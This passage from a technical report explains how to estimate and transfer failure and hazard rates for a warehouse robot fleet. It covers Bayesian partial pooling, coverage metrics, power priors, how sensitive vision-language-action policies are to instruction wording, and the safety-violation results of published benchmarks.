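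F may not be exchangeable with the other sites. Judging by its timetable, robots there will spend half their time in crowded aisles, compared with a tenth at A. If the other sites are as quiet as A, F will probably have a higher failure rate than most of them, and the fitted gamma distribution would probably underestimate it.

### Using what is known about each site

A site-level predictor is a recorded feature that helps explain why one site's rate differs from another's. One way to include crowding is to calculate eᵢ, the number of drops expected at site i from its mix of quiet and crowded hours, and to let each site have a multiplier θᵢ. The count then has mean θᵢeᵢ. If the multipliers follow a gamma distribution with shape and rate both equal to α, their mean is 1, their variance is 1/α, and the estimate is

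θᵢ = (α + xᵢ)/(α + eᵢ)

This assumes that sites are exchangeable once the analyst has allowed for crowding, which is easier to defend than assuming it outright.

If we use A's two rates to approximate the fleet's average rates in quiet and crowded aisles, and again assume that D's robots spent 30% of their time in crowded aisles, D's expected count is 2.3 drops. It had six. If the multipliers have a standard deviation of 0.5, α is 4 and D's estimated multiplier is (4 + 6)/(4 + 2.3), or 1.6. Its estimated rate is then 1.2 drops per 1,000 hours.

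The expected rate for F is 1.1, and 95% of multipliers are below 1.94, so the upper value is about 2.2. This is higher than the simpler model's 1.7 because it accounts for F's crowds. But 2.2 is still too low because it ignores the uncertainty in A's two rates.

Five sites can support one predictor at most. With three or four predictors, a regression could match the five rates almost perfectly and still predict F's rate badly. An analyst needs less data if the model lets only some quantities vary between sites. For hard drives with both early defects and later wear, Lewis-Beck and colleagues assume that all groups share one distribution of early failure times, but let the share of defective units and the wear-out times vary. The tote fleet's analyst could assume that crowding multiplies the drop rate by the same factor at every site, and partially pool the sites' overall drop rates.

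Grouping data by type of area rather than by site can also help. Truong-Ba, Cholette and colleagues (2026), in *Coating Breakdown Prediction for Ships and Inspection Planning*, model defects in the protective coatings of ship compartments. They suggest grouping compartments of the same type across different ships, since these deteriorate in similar ways. Likewise, crowded aisles at two warehouses may have more in common than a crowded aisle and a quiet one at the same warehouse.

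### Too few sites to measure the spread

The table treats a and b as known, a shortcut called empirical Bayes that works well when there are many sites. With only five, the between-site standard deviation is very uncertain. A value of half the mean fits the five counts about as well as a value equal to the mean. With the mean held at 0.64, F's upper value is 1.2 under the smaller standard deviation and 1.9 under the larger.

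The method of moments can also give a negative estimate of the variance between sites, which happens when the raw rates vary less than expected by chance. Analysts commonly set the estimate to zero, which turns partial pooling into complete pooling, even though a few similar counts are poor evidence that all sites have the same failure rate.

A full Bayesian analysis avoids both problems by placing priors on the mean and the spread and averaging over their plausible combinations. For the tote fleet, suppose the prior is uniform on the logarithm of the mean and, for any given mean, uniform on standard deviations from zero up to that mean. F's 95% upper value is then about 2.1. The upper value rises to about 2.9 if the standard deviation can be up to twice the mean.

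So a modest change in the prior affects the answer more here than replacing the shortcut with the full analysis. The operator should state the prior and show how the answer changes under others. Truong-Ba and colleagues state theirs, using normal distributions for the average parameters on a logarithmic scale and uniform distributions for the spread between compartments. Records from comparable fleets could justify a narrower prior. For example, Waymo's injury crash rates varied by less than a factor of two between cities, although an operator would have to argue that its warehouses are as alike as those cities were.

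Pooling becomes difficult when no site has recorded any events, though a single site without events causes no special difficulty, as E's estimate shows. If none of the five sites had dropped a tote in 28,000 hours, the upper bound on their combined rate would be 0.11 per 1,000 hours. But the counts would contain almost no information about how much the sites differed, so the upper value for F would depend heavily on the prior for the spread.

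### Robots that share a cause of failure

Suppose ten robots work at each of the five sites. Treating them as 50 separate units doesn't solve the problem of having too few sites, because robots at the same site share conditions. The ten at D, for example, share a floor, a network, a staff and a supply of totes. Their records show how much individual robots vary around D's average, but not how much warehouses vary, which the operator needs to know for F. Adding robots at A makes the estimate of A's rate more precise but leaves the number of sites at five.

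The Poisson model also assumes that drops are independent, but a temporary cause such as a wet patch or a network fault might make several robots drop their totes on the same afternoon. If D's six drops came from three incidents with two drops each, the analyst has only three independent events there. Counting incidents instead of drops lowers the estimated between-site standard deviation from 0.54 to 0.21 and the chi-squared statistic from 13.3 to 5.7. Chance would produce a statistic at least that large 22% of the time.

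The log must therefore record a time and a probable cause for every drop, so that the analyst can estimate the rate of incidents and the average number of drops per incident separately. The analyst should also avoid merging drops into one incident too freely, since two robots that lose their grip on the same kind of tote a month apart may have had separate incidents.

### Practice in nuclear plants and engineering fleets

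Nuclear engineers have long had this problem, because any one plant has few failures of a given component. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's standard risk models use industry-wide gamma distributions for failure rates and beta distributions for the probability that a component fails when called on. The commission's guide to the statistics is the *Handbook of Parameter Estimation for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, by Atwood, LaChance and colleagues (2003).

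Idaho National Laboratory's *The Empirical Bayes Analysis as Implemented in RADS is Described Below* explains how RADS, a nuclear reliability program, pools data from several plants. For failures on demand, RADS fits a beta distribution to the plants' records. It reports this distribution with a 90% interval, along with a mean and interval for each plant. It then applies Kass and Steffey's correction for uncertainty in the fitted distribution. The correction leaves each plant's mean unchanged and widens its interval somewhat.

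In the tote fleet's table, rows A to E correspond to the plant-specific results and row F to the overall distribution. RADS takes the overall interval directly from the fitted distribution, as the table does for F's 1.7. Doing so matters more for a fleet with five sites than for an industry with dozens of plants.

Computing limits partly explain the use of such shortcuts. *Bayesian inference in probabilistic risk assessment* notes that an earlier guide focused on empirical Bayes and a related two-stage method because of the software and computers available at the time. Standard software can now run the full analysis, so a robot operator has little reason to use a shortcut instead.

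Bull and colleagues used the full Bayesian approach on alternators and turbochargers in Scania trucks. Operators run these parts until they fail because drivers can't sense a failure coming. One group of trucks supplied only a single observation for fitting the model. The journal version reports improvements of 15% and 13% in a measure of predictive performance. These gains are for groups that already had some data, so they don't show how well the model would predict failures in a new group.

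*Inter-turbine Modelling of Wind-Farm Power using Multi-task Learning* (2025) shows how to use engineering knowledge to decide which data to pool. All the turbines in the study have the same maximum power, but how their output approaches it depends on their location. Operators also limit some turbines' output more often than others', so data from a frequently limited turbine can help to predict how the rest will behave under the same limits. The paper also describes similar work on helicopter blades and turbine foundations, in which pooling reduced the uncertainty for structures with little data.

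Even machines built to the same specification can differ enough to need partial pooling. In *Active learning for regression in engineering populations*, Clarkson, Bull and colleagues (2024) measured the roughness of metal cut by seven nominally identical tools as the tools wore out. They combined partial pooling with a rule for choosing when to inspect a tool. This gave a lower expected cost and fewer inspections than modelling each tool separately.

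None of these studies involves robots run by learned policies, but the gamma-Poisson model needs only counts and exposure, so an operator can apply it directly to a robot fleet. If sites logged their hours on different software releases, part of the apparent spread in their failure rates may come from the software, as it may in Waymo's cities. The operator should therefore pool only data from the same release, or include the release as a predictor once there are enough drops to estimate its effect.

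## Judging whether two sites are similar enough to share evidence

Partial pooling treats the five existing tote sites as equally relevant to site F. An operator may instead think that F resembles site A more than site D, and want A's record to count for more. Whether it should depends on whether F has the same conditions as A, and on whether robots drop totes equally often at the two sites when the recorded conditions are the same. A surveyor with a camera can check many of the conditions before any robot works at F, but comparing the drop rates requires counts of drops, which are rare.

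### Counting new combinations of conditions

Combinatorial coverage, a measure from software testing, counts combinations of conditions instead of treating each condition separately. In *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) adapted it to compare two datasets. The analyst chooses a size t, often 2, and lists every combination of t values that occurs in each dataset. Cody and Freeman (2023), in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics*, give the coverage difference of a new dataset B from an old dataset A as

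|Bₜ \ Aₜ| / |Bₜ|

where Aₜ and Bₜ are the two lists and Bₜ \ Aₜ contains the combinations that occur only in B. The result is 0 if A includes all of B's combinations and 1 if it includes none.

Suppose the tote fleet's logs record whether an aisle is quiet or crowded, bright or dim, and flat or on a ramp. Site A has no ramps, and its robots work in dim light only in quiet aisles. Site F has dim, crowded aisles and a bright, quiet ramp.

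| Conditions compared | Pairs at A | Pairs at F | Pairs only at F |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and light | quiet–bright, quiet–dim, crowded–bright | quiet–bright, crowded–bright, crowded–dim | crowded–dim |
| People and floor | quiet–flat, crowded–flat | quiet–flat, crowded–flat, quiet–ramp | quiet–ramp |
| Light and floor | bright–flat, dim–flat | bright–flat, dim–flat, bright–ramp | bright–ramp |

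Three of F's nine pairs are new, so the coverage difference is 33%. Two of the three are new only because they include a ramp, which A doesn't have. *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement* (Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker, 2021), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, describes a filter that removes any new combination containing a smaller new one. Here the filter would leave one new value, the ramp, and one new pair, crowded–dim.

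The direction of the comparison matters. Only one of A's seven pairs, quiet–dim, is missing at F, a difference of 14%. Kuhn and colleagues also define a similarity ratio, the number of shared combinations divided by the number found in either dataset. For A and F, it is 60% in both directions. This makes it a poor guide to transfer, because conditions found only at A lower the ratio but do no harm when the operator applies A's rates to F.

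Kuhn's *Assured Autonomy* compares satellite images of aircraft from southern and northern California, using 12 recorded features divided into three ranges each. The southern set had 21,151 images and the northern set 10,849. Only 2% of the southern set's combinations of ranges from two features were missing from the northern set, but 12% of the northern set's combinations were missing from the southern set. A model trained on the larger southern set did worse when moved north, while a model trained in the north did no worse in the south. This is consistent with the difference in coverage, but results from two regions are little evidence that coverage generally matches how well a model transfers.

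Cody and Freeman tested the idea on six public datasets with three simple classifiers. The measure usually distinguished correctly classified data from misclassified data, but how well varied greatly by dataset. They also measured the reverse, the share of training combinations missing from the test data, because it tracked errors better. That result is odd if new combinations cause the errors.

The measure also ignores how often each combination occurred, as does the method of Christensen and colleagues. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out that many faults in ordinary software appear every time a particular combination occurs, so testing that combination once finds them. Learned models also depend on how often each combination appeared in training. In a pilot study, uneven frequencies sometimes improved performance and sometimes reduced it, and adding data did not always help. A coverage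 difference of 33% therefore can't be converted into a failure rate.

### Comparing images as the policy represents them

Written conditions may not describe the inputs the policy receives. In Cowling's lighting experiment, the front camera's images under normal light were 47% more saturated than the training images, even though the room was at about the same lux level as in training. The images from the much darker room matched the training colours closely. Comparing lux levels would therefore have given the wrong answer about which setting was closer to training in colour.

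Comparing images directly avoids this, but it requires a measure of distance. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, use the policy's own embedding, the list of numbers into which it converts an image before choosing a movement. Their method predicts a success rate in four steps:

1. Compute embeddings for images from ordinary operation.
2. Measure how far each new image's embedding is from its nearest ordinary neighbours, using 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them.
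3. Set a threshold so that the share of ordinary images beyond it equals the policy's ordinary failure rate.
4. Predict that the failure rate in the new condition will equal the share of new images beyond the threshold.

Majumdar and colleagues produced the new images with editing software, then checked the predictions in more than 500 trials on a real robot. They tested two grasping policies, which each succeeded about 65% of the time in ordinary conditions, under twelve changes to those conditions. Changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut one policy's success to about 10%, while a person standing close by made little difference. The method correctly predicted that the table would matter more. Its average error was 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. With real photographs instead of edited images, the error was about 20 points for both, although there were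 only about 20 photographs per condition.

An operator could carry the robot's camera around site F and use the same method to find the aisles that look least familiar to the policy. The method can't detect differences that don't show in images, such as heavier totes. It also needs failures to be common. A threshold that flags 35% of ordinary images is easy to set, but site A had one drop per 2,500 hours, and no realistic set of photographs would be large enough to set a threshold for an event that rare.

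### Weighting differences by their effect on failures

A sensitive enough test will find differences between any two warehouses. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of prediction models for tables of data, examined four datasets on which accuracy fell by less than 4.84 percentage points, its threshold for harm. Given one old and one new record from these datasets, five standard methods for detecting changed inputs would still rank the new one as more unusual at least 90% of the time. Such a detector would probably also flag F's differently painted walls, although changes in background and table texture reduced success by less than 5% in *RoboLab*'s simulations. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues for this reason that alarms should distinguish harmful changes from benign ones.

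The physical size of a change is also a poor guide to its effect. In real-robot tests in *Dynamics-Aware Meta-Imitation for Generalization to Unseen Robotic Manipulation* (2026), cutting the light from about 300 lux to 27 reduced a policy's successes from 49 of 50 trials to 46. When the camera's view turned by about 13 degrees, a policy trained on the original view succeeded in 11 of 50. The effects also depended on the task. Sweeping a cylinder was the only task with fewer successes in dim light, but it was the least affected by the new view, with eight successes in ten trials.

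Success does seem to be lower when an object is farther from its positions in the training data. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) compared ten positions of a ball. Success was 45% at the easiest position, which was 9 mm from the nearest training position, and 25% and 22% at the two hardest, which were 38 mm and 60 mm away. Across all ten, the correlation between distance and success was −0.63, just short of statistical significance. In the hardest position the ball was partly out of view, so distance may not have been the only cause.

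For a failure rate, the natural way to weight a difference between sites is to multiply the share of time it affects by the change it makes to the rate. Suppose F's robots will spend 4% of their time in dim, crowded aisles and 5% on the ramp. If dim light raises the crowded rate from 2 to 3 drops per 1,000 hours, it adds 0.04 to F's overall rate. If the drop rate on the quiet ramp is 10, against 0.22 in A's quiet aisles, the ramp adds 0.49, about twelve times as much, though a count of new conditions would weight the two equally.

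The effects are hard to find out. *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* (Lanus and Freeman, 2025) describes one method, which is to remove a combination of conditions from the training data, retrain the model, and see whether it does worse on test cases with that combination. On the satellite images, resolution, landscape type and hour of day affected both false alarms and missed aircraft. Season affected only missed aircraft, and the steepest viewing angle affected neither. Lanus and Freeman warn that including unimportant features can make a coverage figure as misleading as leaving out important ones.

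Retraining a large robot policy for every combination would be expensive, and trials at the new site are cheaper. *Failing Loudly* (2018), a study of methods for detecting changed data, recommends training a classifier to tell old records from new ones, then checking the model's accuracy on the records the classifier most confidently identifies as new. At F, this would mean testing first in the places that look least like A.

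### Testing whether two failure rates are equal

Two sites that match on every recorded condition may still have different failure rates, because something unrecorded may differ. Comparing their drop counts is a direct check, but when drops are rare, such a test has very little power to detect a difference.

Site D had six drops in 3,000 hours and site E had none in 1,000, the widest gap in the fleet. If their rates were equal, each drop would have had a three-in-four chance of happening at D, because D has three quarters of the hours. The probability that all six happened there is 0.75⁶, or about 18%, so the difference is not statistically significant.

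The six drops recorded across D and E are poor evidence that the sites are the same. Even if all six had happened at D, they would not have shown E to be safer at the usual 5% level. That would have taken at least 11 drops at D and none at E. The same calculation gives a 95% upper limit of 1.9 for the ratio of E's rate to D's, so the data are compatible with E's rate being anywhere from far below D's to nearly twice as high.

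Equivalence testing starts from the assumption that the two sites' rates differ by at least a margin chosen in advance, such as a factor of two, rather than that they are equal. The sites pass only if the data reject this assumption in both directions. For a factor of two, this means the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the rates must lie between ½ and 2. With x₁ and x₂ drops at the two sites, the standard error of the ratio's logarithm is about √(1/x₁ + 1/x₂), so the precision of the comparison depends on the number of drops. The table shows what each site would need for an 80% chance of passing if both have A's raw rate of 0.4 drops per 1,000 hours.

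| Margin | Expected drops needed at each site | Robot hours needed at each site |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1.5 | 104 | 260,000 |
| Factor of 2 | 36 | 90,000 |
| Factor of 3 | 14 | 35,000 |

A site running ten robots around the clock would need about a year to reach 90,000 robot-hours. A one-sided test, which checks only that the new site is not much worse, needs somewhat fewer.

A's existing record is too short to meet the factor-of-two margin, however long F runs. A's four drops alone contribute a standard error of √(1/4), or 0.5, so the interval would extend by a factor of at least 2.3 in each direction. The operator would have to accept a wider margin or wait for more drops at A.

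Testing whether two sites are equivalent takes far fewer attempts when the event is more common. If a robot misses one grasp in 100, each site would need about 3,600 attempts to produce 36 misses. But sites that miss grasps at the same rate may still differ in how often they drop totes.

### Borrowing part of another site's record

Data will rarely prove two sites equivalent, so an operator may prefer to give another site's record partial weight. Medical statisticians do this when they use data from patients in earlier trials to help analyze a new one. *From priors to performance* (Chen, Santos and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main methods, including power priors, commensurate priors and robust mixture priors.

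A power prior raises the likelihood of the old data to a power δ between 0 and 1:

prior(λ) ∝ L(λ | old data)^δ × π₀(λ)

Here π₀ is the prior before either dataset, and δ ranges from 0, which ignores the old data, to 1, which gives them full weight. For drops, the old site's likelihood is proportional to λ^(x₀) e^(−λt₀), where x₀ is its number of drops and t₀ its hours. Raising this to the power δ multiplies both x₀ and t₀ by δ. With δ = 0.25, A's four drops in 10,000 hours count as one drop in 2,500 hours.

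The same arithmetic works for several sites, each with its own δ. *BayesPPDSurv* (2024), a program for planning clinical trials, applies power priors to hazard rates with a separate discount for each historical dataset. *Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data* (2026), a review, describes a version that estimates the discounts together, so the data from each source affect the other sources' weights.

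A commensurate prior centres the new site's rate on the old one's. For drops, it could treat the logarithm of F's rate as normally distributed around the logarithm of A's. With a standard deviation of 0.1, F's rate would probably be within about 20% of A's, while with a standard deviation of 1 the two could differ by a factor of seven. The prior on this standard deviation gives some weight to very small values and some to large ones, and the new site's data shift weight between them. The hierarchical model instead centres every site's rate on a fleet mean.

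A robust mixture prior combines a prior from the old site with one broad enough to allow for a very different rate. Suppose the operator gives each a weight of one half. The prior from site A's record is a gamma distribution with shape 5 and rate 10, in thousands of hours, and the broad prior is a gamma distribution with shape 1 and a mean of 2 drops per 1,000 hours. The new site's data then increase the weight of whichever prior predicted them better. Site E's record of no drops has a probability of 0.62 under the prior from A and 0.33 under the broad prior, so the weight of A's prior rises to 65%. Site D's six drops have a probability of 0.009 under the prior from A and 0.057 under the broad prior, so the weight of A's prior falls to 13%.

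### The cost of borrowing from the wrong site

The table shows the results of using these priors for sites E and D, each borrowing evidence from site A. It also shows what would happen if the operator ran a new site for 1,000 hours and accepted it when the 95% upper bound on its drop rate was below 2 drops per 1,000 hours.

| Use of A's record | Upper bound for E | Upper bound for D | Chance of accepting a site with a true rate of 0.4 | Chance of accepting a site with a true rate of 3 |
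|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.00 | 3.95 | 0% | 0% |
| Power prior, δ = 0.25 | 1.36 | 2.39 | 94% | 20% |
| Power prior, δ = 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.80 | over 99% | 82% |
| Power prior, δ = 1 | 0.83 | 1.30 | over 99% | over 99% |
| Robust mixture | 1.31 | 3.31 | 67% | 5% |

All rates and bounds are per 1,000 hours. Borrowing helps a lot when the new site is like A. Without borrowing, 1,000 hours can never be enough, because even a record with no drops gives a bound of 3.

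Full borrowing is dangerous when the new site is unlike A. It gives D an upper bound of 1.30, well below D's raw rate of 2.0. The operator would reject a new site only after 11 drops in 1,000 hours, although a site with A's rate would average 0.4. Even at δ = 0.5, a site well over the limit would usually pass. The robust mixture accepts such a site only 5% of the time, but it also rejects a third of the sites that are as good as A.

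Making the broad part of the mixture too vague weakens the protection. If its mean were 20 drops per 1,000 hours instead of 2, it would spread its probability over so many implausible rates that it would predict D's six drops less well. The prior from A would then keep 37% of the weight instead of 13%. *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component* (2025) found a similar effect in simulated clinical trials, where mixtures with a very vague component could produce more false positives when old and new data disagreed strongly.

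### Choosing how much to borrow

A normalized power prior estimates δ from the data too, treating it as another unknown with its own prior, but a few drops provide little information about δ. If δ is equally likely beforehand to be anywhere between 0 and 1, its average is 0.5. E's record raises the average to about 0.55, and D's lowers it to about 0.33. So even at D, the fleet's worst site, the method would on average still count about a third of A's record.

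More data would not fully solve this. In a class of models that includes Poisson regression, the estimate of δ approaches 0 as both records grow if they differ at all, but it does not approach 1 even if they agree perfectly. Shen (2023) proves this in *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior*. Only the first result matches the natural expectation, described in *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022), that the estimate should approach 0 if the records conflict and 1 if they agree.

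A fixed δ should also depend on the length of the old record. *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026) shows that, for a given disagreement between the old and new data, the best δ shrinks as the old dataset grows, so the amount borrowed levels off. If A's record grew from 10,000 hours to 100,000, keeping the same δ would borrow ten times as many hours, so the operator should reduce δ.

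Analysts can use the similarity of conditions to help set δ before the new site has any outcomes. Chen and colleagues describe a method that uses propensity scores, here the estimated probability that an hour with given recorded conditions came from F rather than A. The analyst groups hours with similar scores and borrows more in groups where the two sites overlap more. For the tote fleet, the analyst could borrow substantially for bright, flat aisles but not at all for the ramp. The method still assumes that hours with the same recorded conditions have similar failure rates, which the analyst can't check from the overlap.

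Engineers who monitor groups of bridges, buildings or machines have the same problem, because they often have damage records for only a few. Clarkson and colleagues describe a technique called domain adaptation, which transforms measurements from a well-documented structure and a poorly documented one to reduce the distance between the two sets of measurements. Engineers can then apply the first structure's damage labels to the second. Researchers have tried this on laboratory models of three-storey buildings and on rotating machinery. The distance before the transformation could serve as a measure of similarity, but a small distance afterwards shows only that the transformation made the measurements look alike. The same vibration could still mean damage in one building and normal wear in the other, so engineers have to inspect at least a few cases in the second building before they rely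 on the borrowed labels.

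## Carrying rates from one instructed task to another

A robot can also take on a new task at a site where it already works. Suppose the tote fleet's operator adds a thirteenth command, "put the tote on the top shelf". Site A's floor, lighting and staff stay the same, but its 4 drops in 10,000 hours all happened while robots were following the other twelve commands.

### One network, any instruction

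The tote fleet's operator can list its commands, but a generalist policy accepts any sentence, so nobody can list everything people may ask of it, let alone test it all. One neural network carries out every task, so retraining it to fix one task may change how it does the others. A new wording can also change what the robot does, even when the scene is the same.

A common fault is that the robot does a familiar task instead of the requested one. *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies* (Gökmen, Topcu and colleagues, 2026) tested π0.5 on LIBERO-PRO, an altered version of the simulated tabletop benchmark LIBERO. The policy succeeded in 96.4% of attempts when only the wording of the instruction changed, but in 26.0% when the task itself changed. Often the arm was capable of the right movement but went to the wrong object. When a program given the target's position steered the policy's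 movements toward it, without retraining, success on a set of difficult held-out tasks rose from 5.3% to 20.6%. Steering can only make movements the policy already has more likely, so at least some of the failures came from choosing the wrong movement.

The chance of fumbling a grasp may therefore carry over to a new task even when the chance of grasping the wrong object does not, so an operator should count the two kinds of failure separately.

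### Predicting success from other tasks

Results on some tasks help predict results on others. *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection* (Anwar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) treats testing as filling in a grid, with a row for each policy and a column for each task. A small neural network predicts the distribution of outcomes in every cell, including untested ones. Its inputs are an arbitrary label for the policy and a list of numbers representing the task's written description. Standard methods for turning text into numbers put too much weight on nouns, so opening a drawer might look much like closing one. Anwar and colleagues therefore give the verbs a weight of 0.8 and the whole sentence 0.2.

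Testing starts with three trials of every policy on one random task. The program then usually picks the cell where the predictions of plausible versions of the network differ most, the same principle Liao and colleagues used to choose test conditions. It lowers the score of any task that would require rearranging the scene or changing robots. After three trials in the chosen cell, it retrains the network and picks again.

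Anwar and colleagues tested this method on four sets of existing results, covering between 29 and 81 tasks. It generally estimated the average performance in each cell more accurately than random testing did for the same experimental effort. It was only marginally better at predicting the full distribution of outcomes, which would matter more for rare failures. Language descriptions of the tasks helped most where tasks differed mainly in the object, such as picking up milk or shrimp. But task representations fitted to the complete results did even better, so the descriptions left out something that affects performance, possibly the layout of the scene, since the network received no images.

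Yang, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?*, use a simpler model with one number for each policy's capability and one for each task's difficulty. If p is the chance of success,

p/(1 − p) = capability/difficulty

They fitted the model to 395,092 simulated trials of 44 policies on four benchmarks. To test it, they hid all of one policy's results on one benchmark and predicted them from its results on other benchmarks. The predicted average score was off by 6.8 percentage points, compared with 11.9 when using the other policies' average on the same tasks.

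This is good evidence that success on different tasks is related, but it has two limits for an operator. The model estimated the difficulty of the hidden tasks from other policies' attempts at them, so it can't rate a task that no policy has tried. An error of 6.8 points is tolerable for a policy that succeeds half the time, but it could mean that a policy with a predicted failure rate of 2% actually fails nearly 9% of the time.

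Even the ranking of policies doesn't always carry over. Four policies ranked in the same order in *RoboLab*'s simulated tasks as in RoboArena's tests on real robots, which would happen by chance one time in 24. But *RoboColosseum* (2026) found that rankings differed between robots, each with its own set of tasks, and changed again after fine-tuning. *LocoManiLab* (2026) compared twelve policies for humanoid robots. Even the policy that did best on unseen tasks succeeded only 25.2% of the time on them, compared with 80.2% on familiar tasks.

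### Wording, clutter and task length

*RoboLab* has 120 simulated pick-and-place tasks, each with vague, default and specific versions of its instruction. With ten attempts per task, π0.5 succeeded 28.0% of the time with the default wording and 15.3% with the vague wording, although the scenes and goals were identical.

More detailed instructions don't always help. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) reports that π0.5 did worse with both underspecified and overspecified instructions, even when the target object was in a fixed position. In *SafeStage*, adding a description of the hazard and the necessary precaution cut the average success of four policies by about a third.

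Other results depend heavily on how researchers reword the instructions. *RoboSeed* (2026) tested the ABot-M0 policy on LIBERO-Plus, which has 10,030 altered versions of LIBERO tasks. The policy's failure rate was about five times as high with rewritten instructions as on the standard tasks. By contrast, Gökmen and colleagues' result for π0.5 on LIBERO-PRO is almost the same as the 96.6% that *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured on the standard tasks.

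| Change to the instruction | Policy | Success with usual wording | Success with changed wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaguer (*RoboLab*) | π0.5 | 28.0% | 15.3% |
| Added safety precaution (*SafeStage*) | Average of four | 33.7% | 22.0% |
| Rewritten, LIBERO-Plus (*RoboSeed*) | ABot-M0 | 96.8% | 83.9% |
| Reworded, LIBERO-PRO (Gökmen and colleagues) | π0.5 | 96.6% | 96.4% |

*IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) concludes that a single figure for "language robustness" would depend substantially on how the test's designers reworded the instructions. It also finds that a model's tolerance of visual changes is a poor guide to its tolerance of new wording. Cosmos Policy, for example, ranked second on general robustness but fifth on paraphrases.

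The two kinds of change are also hard to separate. *SimpleMemVLA* (2026) points out that LIBERO-Plus's tests of changed tables and cameras add a tag such as "table 1" to the instruction, so they change the wording slightly too. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) attributes sensitivity to wording to policies that process the image and the words together, so two equivalent sentences produce different internal signals and then different movements. A paraphrase that is harmless in one scene may therefore cause a failure in another.

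Clutter and task length also affect success rates. In *RoboLab*, most policies succeeded less often when there were more objects on the table. Success also fell as the number of steps rose, but the kind of step seems to matter as much. π0.5 succeeded about 20% of the time on tasks with seven steps and never on tasks slightly shorter or longer. Most of the seven-step results came from one task that repeats the same easy movement with several blocks. The benchmark's difficulty ratings, which combine the number of steps with the skill they need, didn't consistently predict success either. π0.5 succeeded on 29.7% of attempts at simple tasks, 31.5% at moderate ones and 13.5% at complex ones.

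These averages give little information about any single task. With ten attempts, a measured success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 30 percentage points. *RoboLab* recommends at least 100 attempts for conclusions about one task.

### Why hazards may not follow success

*SafeCasa* (2026), a dataset on household robots, sorts attempts into safe successes, safe failures (such as being unable to pick up a kettle), unsafe successes (such as carrying a full kettle over someone's lap) and unsafe failures.

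Fan and colleagues added safety checks to existing simulated tasks without changing the tasks themselves. The checks detect contact forces above 200 newtons, nearby objects moved by more than 5 mm, tilted loads and similar events. The table gives the results for π0.5, with 200 attempts in each group of tasks.

| LIBERO tasks | Task failures | Attempts with a violation | Most common violation |
|---|---|---|---|
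| Move a bowl from various places to a plate | 1.0% | 24.5% | Moved a nearby object |
| Put various groceries in a basket | 0.0% | 2.0% | Force and moved objects equally |
| Various goals, such as opening a drawer | 1.0% | 32.5% | Excessive force |
| Longer tasks | 11.5% | 30.5% | Excessive force |

An operator with only the grocery results would have predicted the failure rate on the "various goals" tasks to within one percentage point but underestimated the violation rate by a factor of 16. The type of violation also changed, so no single multiplier could correct the prediction.

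Across all the policies that Fan and colleagues compared on the same starting scenes, 58% of failed attempts had a violation, against 22% of successful ones. Much of this difference arises because some groups of tasks are harder both to complete and to do without a violation. Within a group, a policy's rank on success only weakly predicted its rank on safety. On one set of kitchen tasks, five policies had success rates ranging from 43% to 82%, but their violation rates were all between 48% and 51%.

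Some of the danger seems to come from the task rather than the policy. On 26 of 58 tasks, even the policy with the best record had some unsafe successes. When moving an item from a drawer to a counter, every policy committed a violation in every success. For tasks like this, another policy's record on the same task may predict the hazard better than a policy's own record on other tasks.

A policy can also have a low violation rate because it rarely gets as far as the dangerous step. In *SafeStage*, the policy GR00T left an unsafe final state least often, in 39% of attempts at the relevant tasks, but it completed only 11% of all tasks. An update that made it more capable could raise its hazard rate.

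Changing the wording of an instruction can reduce one hazard while increasing another. When the instruction in *SafeStage* described the precaution to take, unsafe final states fell from 52% to 46% of attempts, but violations during the movement rose from 68% to 78%. An operator who adds a warning to an instruction should therefore measure the hazard rates again.

All these figures come from simulations without people, and a violation is only a stand-in for a hazardous event. Halving the force limit to 100 newtons would raise the average violation rate on the LIBERO tasks from 22% to 39%. Fan and colleagues also ran a small trial on a real arm that checked for two kinds of violation and found 4 unsafe successes among 26.

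### Estimating hazards from shared movements

A better approach than transferring a whole task's hazard rate is to divide the task into movements. For one attempt, the expected number of hazardous events is

H = Σ nₖfₖcₖ

Here nₖ is the number of times the task uses movement k, fₖ is the chance of a fault each time, and cₖ is the chance that the fault endangers someone.

The fault rates are the part most likely to carry over between tasks. A robot that loses its grip on one smooth box will probably lose it on a similar one, and an arm that swings fast or reaches past people in one task may do so in others. The consequences of a fault depend on the task. A lost grip matters far more if the load is hot soup or a knife, or if it hangs two metres above an aisle. The weighting that Anwar and colleagues give to verbs would make "pick up the spoon" and "pick up the knife" look nearly identical,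 which is reasonable for predicting success but not injuries.

The tote fleet's new command gives an example, again with invented data. Suppose A's robots made 20 carries an hour, or 200,000 in all, each taking a tote from a low shelf to a bench, and lost their grip 40 times. Only four of those losses happened while the robot was travelling and dropped the tote where people walk. The other 36 left it on the shelf or the bench. On the new task, a robot that lost its grip while setting a tote down would drop it from the top shelf into the aisle.

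| Movement | Grip losses in 200,000 carries | Hazardous when the tote goes to a bench | Hazardous when it goes to the top shelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Travelling | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Setting down | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Total | 40 | 4 | 16 |

If the fault rate of each movement stays the same, both tasks have 20 grip losses per 100,000 carries. But the hazard rate rises from 2 to 8 per 100,000, and its 95% upper bound rises from 4.6 to about 12. The falls are also worse, because a 12 kg tote dropped from two metres hits the floor with about 235 joules, twice as much as from one metre.

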